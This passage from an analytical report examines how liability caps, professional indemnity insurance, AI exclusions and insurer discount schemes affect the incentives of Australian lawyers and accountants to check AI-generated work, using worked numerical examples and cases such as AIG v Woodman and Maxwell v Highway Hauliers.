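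Hicks lists what it takes to catch each kind of mistake. The last column uses the earlier result that a firm with a $2 million cap and a 0.5% chance of disaster will pay up to $10,000 for extra checking.

| Mistake | What catches it | Would a cap discourage the check? |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free online lookup | No, the check costs almost nothing |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Someone reading the case | Rarely, unless there are hundreds of sources |
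| A case that a higher court has overturned | A subscription service that tracks later decisions | No, for firms that already subscribe |
| A weak argument or an unnecessary concession | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute | Possibly, because this means redoing much of the work |

Better models and free lookup tools are removing the mistakes in the first row, the ones courts have punished. The remaining errors will increasingly be those in the last row, which take expensive experts to find. A cap is most likely to affect these errors, which are also the hardest for a client to prove.

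### One faulty template in 200 jobs

AI also changes how losses are distributed, because it makes errors correlated. According to Law Gazette, an error that once affected one matter can now quickly spread to many.

Suppose an accounting firm builds one AI template for restructuring small businesses and charges each client less than $100,000. The template gets a tax rule wrong, the firm uses it in 200 jobs, and each client loses $300,000, for a total of $60 million. The chartered accountants' scheme affects only damages above $2 million from a single cause of action, according to the ACT Government's copy of the current scheme, so each claim is well below the cap. If every client sues and wins, the firm owes the full $60 million.

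Now suppose the firm makes the same mistake in a single job for a client with much more at stake, who loses $60 million. The firm owes $2 million and the client bears $58 million. Even if the fee were $500,000 or more, the cap would be $20 million and the client would bear $40 million.

For a firm that could pay all its debts, cutting the chance of the error by one percentage point would therefore save $600,000 in expected damages across the 200 jobs, but only $20,000 on the single job. The cap does not weaken the firm's incentive to take care over a template used for many small clients.

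That changes if a court treats the 200 claims as one, as the "originating cause" wording in CPA Australia's scheme might suggest. A firm that won this argument would owe $2 million in total, or $10,000 to each client who lost $300,000. The Act seems to rule the argument out, but a firm would probably try it with $58 million at stake.

### What the insurer pays, and who pays the rest

Grouping claims is common in indemnity insurance, though doubtful under the Act. A policy usually limits what the insurer will pay for each claim, and often for the whole year as well. Many also have an aggregation clause, which treats related claims as one claim with one limit.

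Suppose the firm's policy pays up to $2 million per claim and $4 million a year. The table ignores the excess and legal costs.

| Situation | Insurer pays | Firm still owes | Client bears because of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 losses of $300,000, grouped as one claim | $2m | $58m | Nothing |
| 200 losses of $300,000, separate claims | $4m | $56m | Nothing |
| 200 losses of $300,000, separate claims, no yearly limit | $60m | Nothing | Nothing |
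| One loss of $60m | $2m | Nothing | $58m |

Which row applies depends on the wording of the clause. In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), more than 200 investors had claimed against solicitors over two failed holiday developments. The policy grouped claims that came from similar mistakes in related transactions. The UK Supreme Court held that claims from investors in the same development could be grouped, but claims from the two developments could not be combined. Under that wording, 200 unconnected businesses that received the same bad tax advice would probably have 200 separate claims, but these would probably count as one under a clause that groups all claims with one originating cause.

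Grouping claims can also help the firm. If the excess is $20,000 per claim and each of the 200 clients loses $15,000, the insurer pays nothing on separate claims and the firm bears the whole $3 million. If the clause groups the claims, the firm pays one excess and the insurer pays $2 million.

CPA Australia warns its members that they are liable for any difference between what the policy pays and the cap, according to the NSW Government Gazette (2025). The cap does not affect the 200 claims, so the firm owes everything the policy does not cover, which is at least $56 million. Few small practices could pay that. If the firm had $5 million in assets and the insurer paid $4 million, each client would recover $45,000, or 15% of the loss. Together the clients would bear $51 million, almost as much as the single client bears because of the cap.

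A small firm's lack of money therefore weakens its incentive to test the template, much as a cap would. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of error is worth $600,000 in total but only $50,000 to a firm with $5 million to lose. Raising the liability cap would not change this. A higher yearly insurance limit would strengthen the incentive if the insurer charged less to firms that test their templates.

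If the 200 claims use up the policy's yearly limit, the firm might also lose its cap on other work, because the cap depends on the amount payable under the policy. The next client with a $10 million loss could argue that nothing is payable and that the firm owes the full amount. Some policies restore the limit once after it runs out, which would reduce this risk.

### Whether the AI supplier pays

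A firm facing such claims might try to recover from the AI supplier. Suppliers generally pass this liability to the firm because they reason that it reviews the output before anyone else sees it. Insurance Insider US reports that AI suppliers are not being named in negligence cases where a law firm relied on their tools.

Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* explains the difficulty using *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case. The AI system's output included a nonexistent legal provision, formatted like part of the statutory rules. But the output also warned that the wording could not be verified and strongly recommended checking it against the current rules. A professional who ignored that warning could hardly blame the supplier for not giving one.

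The contract is a further obstacle, because business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the accounting firm paid $30,000 a year for its AI system under such a contract, it could recover at most $30,000 of the $60 million loss. An Australian court can strike out unfair terms in standard-form contracts with small businesses, so a small practice might be able to challenge the limit. A large firm usually could not, but it has more power to negotiate a better contract.

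Proportionate liability could in theory reduce the firm's share by assigning some of the blame to the AI supplier. But this works only if the supplier is also liable to the client, who usually has no contract with the supplier and may not know which system the firm used. The firm is therefore more likely to bear the whole share, up to any cap.

In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given legal help to a woman who then broke a settlement with the insurer. Mondaq's *Emerging perils of AI providing legal advice* lists the claims as interference with a contract, practising law without a licence and abuse of process. The case may test how far AI suppliers can avoid liability. But Nippon was the woman's opponent rather than a client, so even a win would not establish that a supplier owes damages to a professional, or to the professional's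 clients, for bad advice.

Who bears the loss matters for care because the supplier has the most control over how often the system errs, and a mistake in a popular system can reach hundreds of firms at once. If 200 firms each make one $300,000 error through the same system, each firm faces only a routine claim. The supplier may owe almost nothing, while an insurer that covers all 200 firms owes $60 million.

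### Costs that no cap limits

Firms can face some consequences of careless AI use whatever their liability cap, the simplest being a refund. Rishniw argued in a letter to Deloitte that the final payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards, so the department did not have to show that the errors had cost it anything. A refund clause can therefore let a client recover money when a damages claim would fail. Its weakness is that the amount depends on the fee rather than the harm.

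A client could still design such a clause to encourage checking. In the earlier AI example, a firm with a $2 million cap saves $10,000 a job by choosing the light check over full verification. If the client asked for proof of verification on one job in ten and charged a $100,000 penalty when the firm had none, the expected penalty of $10,000 a job would cancel the saving. The $100,000 penalty is far below any scheme's cap, so the cap would not limit it.

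Discipline can also cause losses that a liability cap doesn't limit. A personal costs order is not damages on a client's claim, and a suspension has no cap. A sole practitioner with fees of $300,000 a year would lose about $150,000 in fees during a six-month suspension, many times the median American penalty. The threat is greatest for litigators, because judges see their mistakes, and much smaller for an accountant whose errors stay in a client's file.

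Losing work could matter more than either to a firm that depends on a few large clients. Deloitte's difficulties do not seem to have made it more cautious about AI in general. The day before the department confirmed the refund, Anthropic announced a partnership that would make its Claude models available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The firm may still have tightened its internal checks, which outsiders cannot observe.

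Government buyers can also write rules on AI into their contracts. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal agencies on technology, has published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI. Deloitte's case shows how such clauses can help. The department had approved one use of AI and learned of two others only after the errors became public, so until then it had no reason to ask for extra checks. If a contract requires a supplier to disclose each use of AI and record how staff checked the output, the agency can withhold payment for a breach without proving a loss, and can act before an error costs anyone money.

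## What professional indemnity insurers now ask about AI, and what they exclude

A government department can find out how a consultant uses AI by writing disclosure into the contract. Most clients have no such clause, but a professional with a liability cap almost always has an insurer, and the insurer can ask about AI every time the policy comes up for renewal. During 2026 many insurers did ask. There is little sign that the answers changed anyone's premium, and most professional indemnity policies still did not mention AI. (Sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

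### The questions at renewal

One English firm owner told the Law Gazette they were amazed by how many questions about AI were on the renewal form. The insurer asked about the firm's policies, its risk plans and what staff were doing with the technology.

Insurers seem to have asked less of most English firms. Maria Shahid, who surveyed the market after August 2026, quotes Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton as saying that insurers with AI questions wanted a summary of how a firm uses AI, not a detailed examination. Another broker, Howden, said most insurers accepted short declarations in place of long forms. Insurers were competing for law firms at the time, and Lockton found that the price of the main layer of cover had fallen by 11% on average relative to firms' fees. An insurer trying to win customers has a reason to ask them fewer questions, as Schwarcz and Wolff found with cyber insurance.

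American insurers of lawyers often ask extra questions about AI even when the application form hasn't changed, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026). Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, say underwriters (the people who decide which risks to accept) are beginning to ask for evidence of acceptable-use policies, staff training and human review.

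Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, from February 2026, has a longer list. It suggests asking accountants how they make sure an AI tool applies current tax law, and what process they use to verify AI-generated accounts and tax returns. This is a law firm's advice to insurers, so it doesn't show what insurers ask in practice.

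Even these questions might not separate careful firms from careless ones, because a firm that does only the light check could truthfully say that a qualified person reviews all AI output. An insurer would need to ask who traced each figure to its source and see the record from a recent job.

Professional standards can make insurers' questions easier to write. McArdle and Benz (2025) note in *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* that the surveyors' mandatory standard requires firms to keep risk registers, document their checks on AI suppliers and tell clients when they use AI. An insurer can ask a surveyor for those documents. The civil engineers' institution has no equivalent standard, so an insurer would have to work out for itself what a careful engineer does.

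Some insurers ask about human review, but none of these accounts of the market describes an insurer that makes it a condition of cover.

### How large a loss insurers expect

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for insurers that sell cover through the Lloyd's of London marketplace, asked its members about the damage AI could do. They rated professional indemnity as the area with the highest potential impact, based on a scenario in which an AI system gives wrong advice that costs a client money (*LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026).

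The Lloyd's Market Association scored each scenario out of five for plausibility and out of five for the size of the loss, then multiplied the two. Professional indemnity had the highest score, 10.72 out of 25, which still counted as only "moderate". A computer outage scored 9.82, an injury in a self-driving car 8.19 and a product recall 4.57.

For professional indemnity, 58% of respondents thought such a loss might reach the full policy limit, compared with 33% across all scenarios. A small Australian practice often buys cover equal to its liability cap, in which case a loss that used up the policy would also reach the cap. But no scenario drew more than 19 responses, so 58% is at most eleven people.

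Some 89% of respondents also thought their customers' existing risk management was adequate for this scenario, although a third did not know whether customers tested their AI properly. The Association says underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. In Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, the head of professional indemnity at the British insurer RSA said insurers were carrying the risk without charging for it.

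Snape reports that in America, seven of the 13 lawyers' insurers surveyed by the broker EPIC in 2026 had more AI-related claims than a year earlier. Bolivar, in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, adds that these insurers cover more than 80% of America's 200 largest law firms and that most planned to raise prices in 2026. The survey counted insurers rather than claims, so it doesn't show how much AI claims rose. Conflicts of interest were still the leading cause of claims, and 11 of the 13 insurers also reported much higher defence costs, so AI probably explains only a small part of the price rises. In England, Howden's John Wooldridge told Shahid that there had been no significant AI claims so far.

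### How broad the exclusions are, and how common

The American insurer Berkley has written one of the broadest AI exclusions. It removes cover for any claim arising from the "actual or alleged" use of AI, or from developing or deploying it, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*, published in May 2026. Francis-Pike and colleagues say Berkley applies such exclusions to professional liability policies as well as to cover for company directors.

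This wording doesn't require AI to be the main cause of the mistake. Suppose an accountant misreads a tax rule without AI's help, then uses a chatbot to shorten the memo. The insurer could argue that the claim arises out of the use of AI. A court might well reject that argument, but the accountant would have to fight the insurer and the client at the same time. Because of the word "alleged", a client's accusation might be enough for the insurer to dispute cover.

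Another exclusion matters much less to professionals. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. It applies to general liability policies, which cover bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so it doesn't affect an accountant's indemnity cover for bad tax advice.

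AI exclusions were not yet widespread in American professional policies in May 2026. Insurance Insider US reports that brokers had seen broad exclusions on policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, and that the insurer Hamilton had used them since 2024. Most professional policies did not mention AI, which insurers call "silent AI". One broker said that insurers were reluctant to damage long relationships with clients by adding a broad exclusion. Some insurers instead covered AI claims up to a lower limit than other claims (a sub-limit). Nobody appears to have counted how many lawyers' or accountants' policies have an AI exclusion or sub-limit.

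AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ross (2026). The requests alone are not evidence that the insurers have applied such limits. Other insurers are extending professional policies to cover generative AI explicitly, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body.

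A policy can also exclude AI losses without mentioning AI. Browne Jacobson points out that indemnity policies often exclude losses that the firm has signed away its right to recover from someone else. Most AI suppliers limit their liability by contract, so a firm could fall under this exclusion by accepting a supplier's standard terms. Australian firms have some protection, because section 68 of the *Insurance Contracts Act 1984* stops an insurer from relying on such a term unless it clearly explained the term's effect in writing before selling the policy.

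Start-ups are selling separate cover for AI. One of them, Testudo, which took part in a Lloyd's programme for new companies, told Ross that it can quote a price within an hour, using high-level facts about the customer's business, what it uses AI for and which company's model it relies on. Testudo also scans American lawsuits to see where claims come from and helps customers reduce those risks. This pricing could reward a firm for choosing a better model or a safer use. It seems much less likely to reward one that spends longer checking each draft, because an insurer can't learn that from high-level facts.

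### Australian solicitors and their compulsory insurers

An Australian solicitor in private practice generally has to insure with one particular provider. Lawcover, which the Law Society of NSW owns, covers solicitors in New South Wales and the two territories. The Legal Practitioners' Liability Committee, a statutory body, covers those in Victoria, Lexon covers those in Queensland, and Law Mutual covers those in Western Australia.

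Law Mutual (WA)'s *2026/2027 Professional Indemnity Insurance Master Policy* (2026) has no AI exclusion. It covers "any kind of civil liability" connected with the legal practice, up to $2 million for each claim including costs. The policy excludes some losses from computer failures, but it does not exclude a client's claim for compensation. If an AI system failed halfway through a job and the client lost money, the insurance should still pay.

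The policy gives insurers very little power to punish carelessness. They cannot cancel the insurance or reduce a payment even if a firm gave false information when it applied. If a firm breaks a term in a way that hampers the handling of a claim, the insurers pay the client and then recover the cost of the breach from the firm. This protects clients well, but it means insurers could not penalise a false answer to a question about AI on the application form, so a firm could claim to verify every draft, never do so, and keep its cover.

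The policy excludes some of the penalties that courts have imposed for invented citations, namely fines and orders that a solicitor personally pay another party's costs. It also excludes fee refunds, such as the one Deloitte gave the employment department, and any damages that a contract adds beyond those the law would award. A client whose contract sets a penalty for unverified AI work can therefore recover it only from a Western Australian solicitor's own money. These amounts are small compared with the cap, but the insurance does not weaken the incentive they provide.

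Lexon's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Renewing & New Practice Questionnaire 2026/27* (2026) has sections on staff, fee income, areas of practice and file reviews, none of which includes a question about AI. That may be partly because Lexon, like the other compulsory insurers, covers every firm and sets premiums mainly by fee income. Even so, *Key risk themes for Australian law firms in 2026*, by the broker Howden, says insurers are taking a growing interest in law firms' AI tools, and warns that it is unclear what policies cover when they don't mention AI. Larger firms buy extra cover above the compulsory layer on the open market, where insurers can choose their own questions.

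ABC Insurance recently tried to compete in the compulsory market in New South Wales, but the state's Attorney General refused to approve its policy for 2025–26 and again for 2026–27. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Request by ABC Insurance Pty Ltd for approval of professional indemnity insurance*, the reasons included concerns that premiums could become unstable and that insurers might do less to help firms manage risk.

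The second reason fits the theory that a monopoly insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work. There is also fairly strong evidence on stability. Deloitte's *Expert Report concerning Solicitors’ Professional Indemnity Insurance in NSW* (October 2024) found that premiums averaged about 1.3% of fees under Lawcover and 5% in England and Wales, where solicitors choose between insurers. In the ACT, a private insurer withdrew in 2021 shortly before renewals were due.

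### Accountants and others who choose their insurer

Accountants' associations require members in public practice to have insurance, and each sets its own rules for the policies. Accountants can buy from any insurer that meets their association's requirements. An insurer can refuse a firm, charge it more or exclude AI, but the firm can go to a rival.

Accounts differ on how these insurers are responding to AI. The law firm Kennedys' *From innovation to indemnity* (September 2025) said that insurers outside the solicitors' market were already starting to add exclusions to professional indemnity policies for AI risks they had never meant to cover. In *Where AI meets PI*, a mid-2026 Insurance Business panel discussion, a broker from Omnisure said that no AI-specific endorsement or standard wording had appeared in Australia. Both could be right if a few insurers have added exclusions to individual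 policies.

On the same panel, the head of professional indemnity at Newline Australia said that AI was not affecting the availability of cover. Newline wanted a qualified and experienced person to verify AI-generated reports before they reach clients. A liability cap may discourage much the same check, but the comment described what insurers would look at and was not a policy term.

Kennedys raises the question of whether the human or the machine made the mistake, which could cause trouble under a silent policy. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe a similar division in the Lloyd's market, where an underwriter may cover a person's failure to notice an AI system's error but expect a technology or cyber policy to cover a fault in the firm's own software. The faulty tax template in 200 jobs could fit either description, because the accountant failed to notice the wrong rule and the firm's own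 tool contained it.

### When an Australian insurer can refuse to pay

If an insurer did require full verification and a firm skipped it, section 54 of the *Insurance Contracts Act* would limit the insurer's response. The section applies to what a policyholder does, or fails to do, after buying the policy.

The insurer may refuse a claim if the breach could reasonably have contributed to the loss, except for any part that the firm proves the breach did not cause. Otherwise the insurer must pay but can deduct whatever the breach cost it. In *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers* (2014), the High Court of Australia made insurers pay for two damaged trucks even though the drivers had not passed a test that the policy required. The insurers had accepted that the missing tests could not have contributed to the losses.

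| What the firm failed to do | Could it have contributed to the client's loss? | Likely result under section 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a wrong tax rate to its source | Yes | Insurer can refuse, unless the firm proves that the check would have missed the error |
| Write an AI policy | Arguable | Depends on whether the policy would have changed how the staff worked |
| Keep the AI system's drafts after the job | No | Insurer pays, less any extra cost of defending the claim |

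An insurer is safest with a condition that names the check a firm must carry out. A condition requiring a written policy or a log is easier to monitor but harder to enforce.

Section 54 may also protect professionals less than it protects truck owners, because indemnity policies are usually claims-made. If a firm skips verification in 2026 and the client sues in 2029, the claim falls under the 2029 policy, which the firm bought after the omission. On its wording, section 54 would not help the firm against an exclusion for unverified AI work in that policy.

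A different section, section 28, covers false answers on the application. Unless the firm lied or was reckless, the insurer can only reduce its payment to what it would have owed had it known the truth. An insurer that would have charged $2,000 more can deduct $2,000, so a careless wrong answer about checking AI output may cost a firm very little. An insurer that would have refused to cover the firm may owe nothing.

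Section 54 also doesn't help much against a broad AI exclusion. An insurer would probably argue that the exclusion defines what the policy covers and doesn't penalise anything the firm did. Even if a court treated the use of AI as an act by the firm, an AI system that produced the mistake would clearly have contributed to the loss. The section would mainly help when the AI didn't contribute to the loss, as with the accountant who only used a chatbot to shorten the memo.

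### How an AI exclusion could remove the cap

The cap applies only if the firm's insurance covers the liability for at least the amount of the cap, so a court could find that a policy excluding AI claims meets neither requirement. The firm would then be uninsured for the claim, and its liability would be unlimited. This is a reading of the Act, as no Australian court seems to have decided the point.

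A firm could reply that the client is suing over professional negligence, which its policy covers, and that the exclusion removes only one way of being negligent. This might satisfy the first part of the test. The second part is harder to satisfy because it concerns the amount payable, and the insurer would pay nothing. The New South Wales court also looked at the actual claim when it found that a group of accountants' policies did not cover the liability at issue, and this favours the stricter reading.

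A sub-limit could have nearly the same effect. Suppose a firm with a $2 million cap has a $2 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for AI claims, and an AI error costs a client $10 million. The policy pays less than the cap, so on this reading the firm loses the cap and owes $9.5 million after the insurer has paid. Brokers might describe the policy as covering AI, and the firm could easily believe that its cap was safe.

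A deduction under section 54 raises the same problem. If the insurer took $50,000 off a $2 million payment because the firm had deleted its drafts, the amount payable would drop just below the cap. Parliament dealt with this problem for defence costs in section 26A but did not mention section 54 deductions. Law Mutual's method avoids the problem because the insurers pay the whole claim and then recover the money from the firm.

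Section 27 of the Act also requires a policy to comply with the association's insurance standards. If those standards don't mention AI, an AI exclusion puts the cap at risk only in cases involving AI. If they forbid AI exclusions, a member whose policy has one might lose the cap in every case, even those unrelated to AI. An association that wanted to protect clients by banning the exclusions would therefore need to warn members before the ban took effect and give them time to change their policies.

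The risk of losing the cap would make a wealthy firm more careful only if the firm knew about that risk when deciding how much to check. A firm that has never compared its policy with the Act will behave as if its liability were capped, and will find out in court that it isn't.

The timing makes this worse, because the Act's cap appears to depend on the policy that applies when the client claims. A firm could do careless AI work in 2026 under a policy that doesn't mention AI, then face the claim in 2029 under one that excludes it. It would lose the cap for work it did when it had good reason to expect both the cap and the insurance.

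An exclusion would also change what each side wants to prove about AI. A client suing a wealthy firm would want to prove that AI caused the mistake, because that could remove the cap. A client suing a sole practitioner with $300,000 would want to keep AI out of the case, because the insurer's $2 million would be most of the money available. In both cases, the professional would be better off if there were no evidence of AI use. Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, but a member who wants the cap has to satisfy the court that their insurance qualifies. Whoever has the burden of proof, firms would have less reason to keep the records that quality reviewers need.

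### Whether insurers reward care

The compulsory insurers adjust their prices for risk. Law Mutual (WA)'s *Annual Information Booklet 2026/2027* (2026) sets out the whole calculation, so a firm can work out what carelessness costs it. A practice with $1 million in fees pays a base premium of $14,341. It gets 5% off, about $705, if all its partners and at least 80% of its other lawyers attend two hours of approved risk training in a year. Accreditation under the law society's quality scheme earns another 7% off in the first year and 5% after that. None of the discounts or loadings mentions AI, and none depends on taking part in a professional standards scheme.

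The table shows what claims cost the same practice, using the highest loading in each case.

| Claims in the five-year period | Extra premium each year | Excess on each claim |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, even for $2m | None | $7,500 |
| Two claims costing at least four times the premiums paid | About $7,200 | $7,500 |
| Three or more claims costing over three times the premiums paid | About $28,700 | $37,500 |

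These charges could change the behaviour of a firm that makes mistakes repeatedly, but they give firms almost no extra reason to guard against a single disastrous error, which is where a cap weakens care most. With a 0.5% chance of error, the $7,500 excess adds an expected cost of $37.50 to a job. Law Mutual doubles the excess for some kinds of carelessness, such as missing a court deadline, and could do the same for unverified AI citations, but that would add only another $37.50.

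Law Mutual can also reduce the heaviest charges for a firm with a bad claims record if the firm asked for advice on managing risk, followed it and paid for an audit to prove it. Rewarding a documented change in how a firm works is much of what supporters of regulation by insurance hope insurers will do, though here it happens only after several claims.

Lexon rewards care before anything goes wrong. A Queensland firm gets 15% off its base levy, with a minimum discount of $1,000 and a maximum of $40,000, if it reviews four files for every author every two months. A named person must confirm each round of reviews, Lexon can check a random sample of firms, and a firm that fails to do the reviews may have to repay the discount. A sole practitioner on the minimum discount would review 24 files a year for about $42 each. That covers a few minutes of a solicitor's time per file, so the discount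 is more likely to encourage a quick look for obvious mistakes than full verification.

It is harder to tell whether these programmes work. Lawcover advises firms with poor claims records and charges a loading to high-risk firms that don't follow its action plan. Deloitte summarises, but did not verify, a study by Finity, Lawcover's actuary. In that study, these firms' claims relative to premiums were four to six times Lawcover's usual level before an advisory visit and one and a half times afterwards. Finity estimated that Lawcover's risk programmes save between $0.1 million and $3 million a year after deducting their cost of about $1 million.

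Firms picked out after an unusually bad run will often improve without help, because bad runs end. Finity assumed they would have stayed just as bad, so its estimate is probably too high. Firms that attended Lawcover's voluntary workshops had claims 14% smaller on average, but careful firms may be more likely to sign up. Across the profession, the number of claims per solicitor has barely changed since 2013. Deloitte adds that the workshops began in 1995, so most of the improvement may have come before 2013, and that claims might have risen without the workshops.

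There is even less evidence for accountants. Deloitte cites figures from the actuaries Taylor Fry showing that chartered accountants' premiums rose from 0.7–1.6% of fees in 2017 to 1–2% in 2020, while their scheme was in force throughout. Premiums depend on the whole insurance market, so this doesn't show that the scheme failed to reduce claims. The rise fits the valuers' complaint to the Griffith researchers that joining a scheme had not made their insurance cheaper.

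Delay weakens these rewards. Deloitte quotes the legal scholar Linda Haller, who argued that a practitioner short of money may knowingly take on too much work because a higher premium is years away. AI makes it easier to take on that extra work, and it saves drafting time immediately. Lexon's file reviews avoid the delay because a firm that skips them can lose the discount in the same year. Lexon could use the same reviews for AI by requiring that one of the four files be AI-assisted and that the reviewer look up every authority cited in it, but it would have to offer far more than $42 a file.
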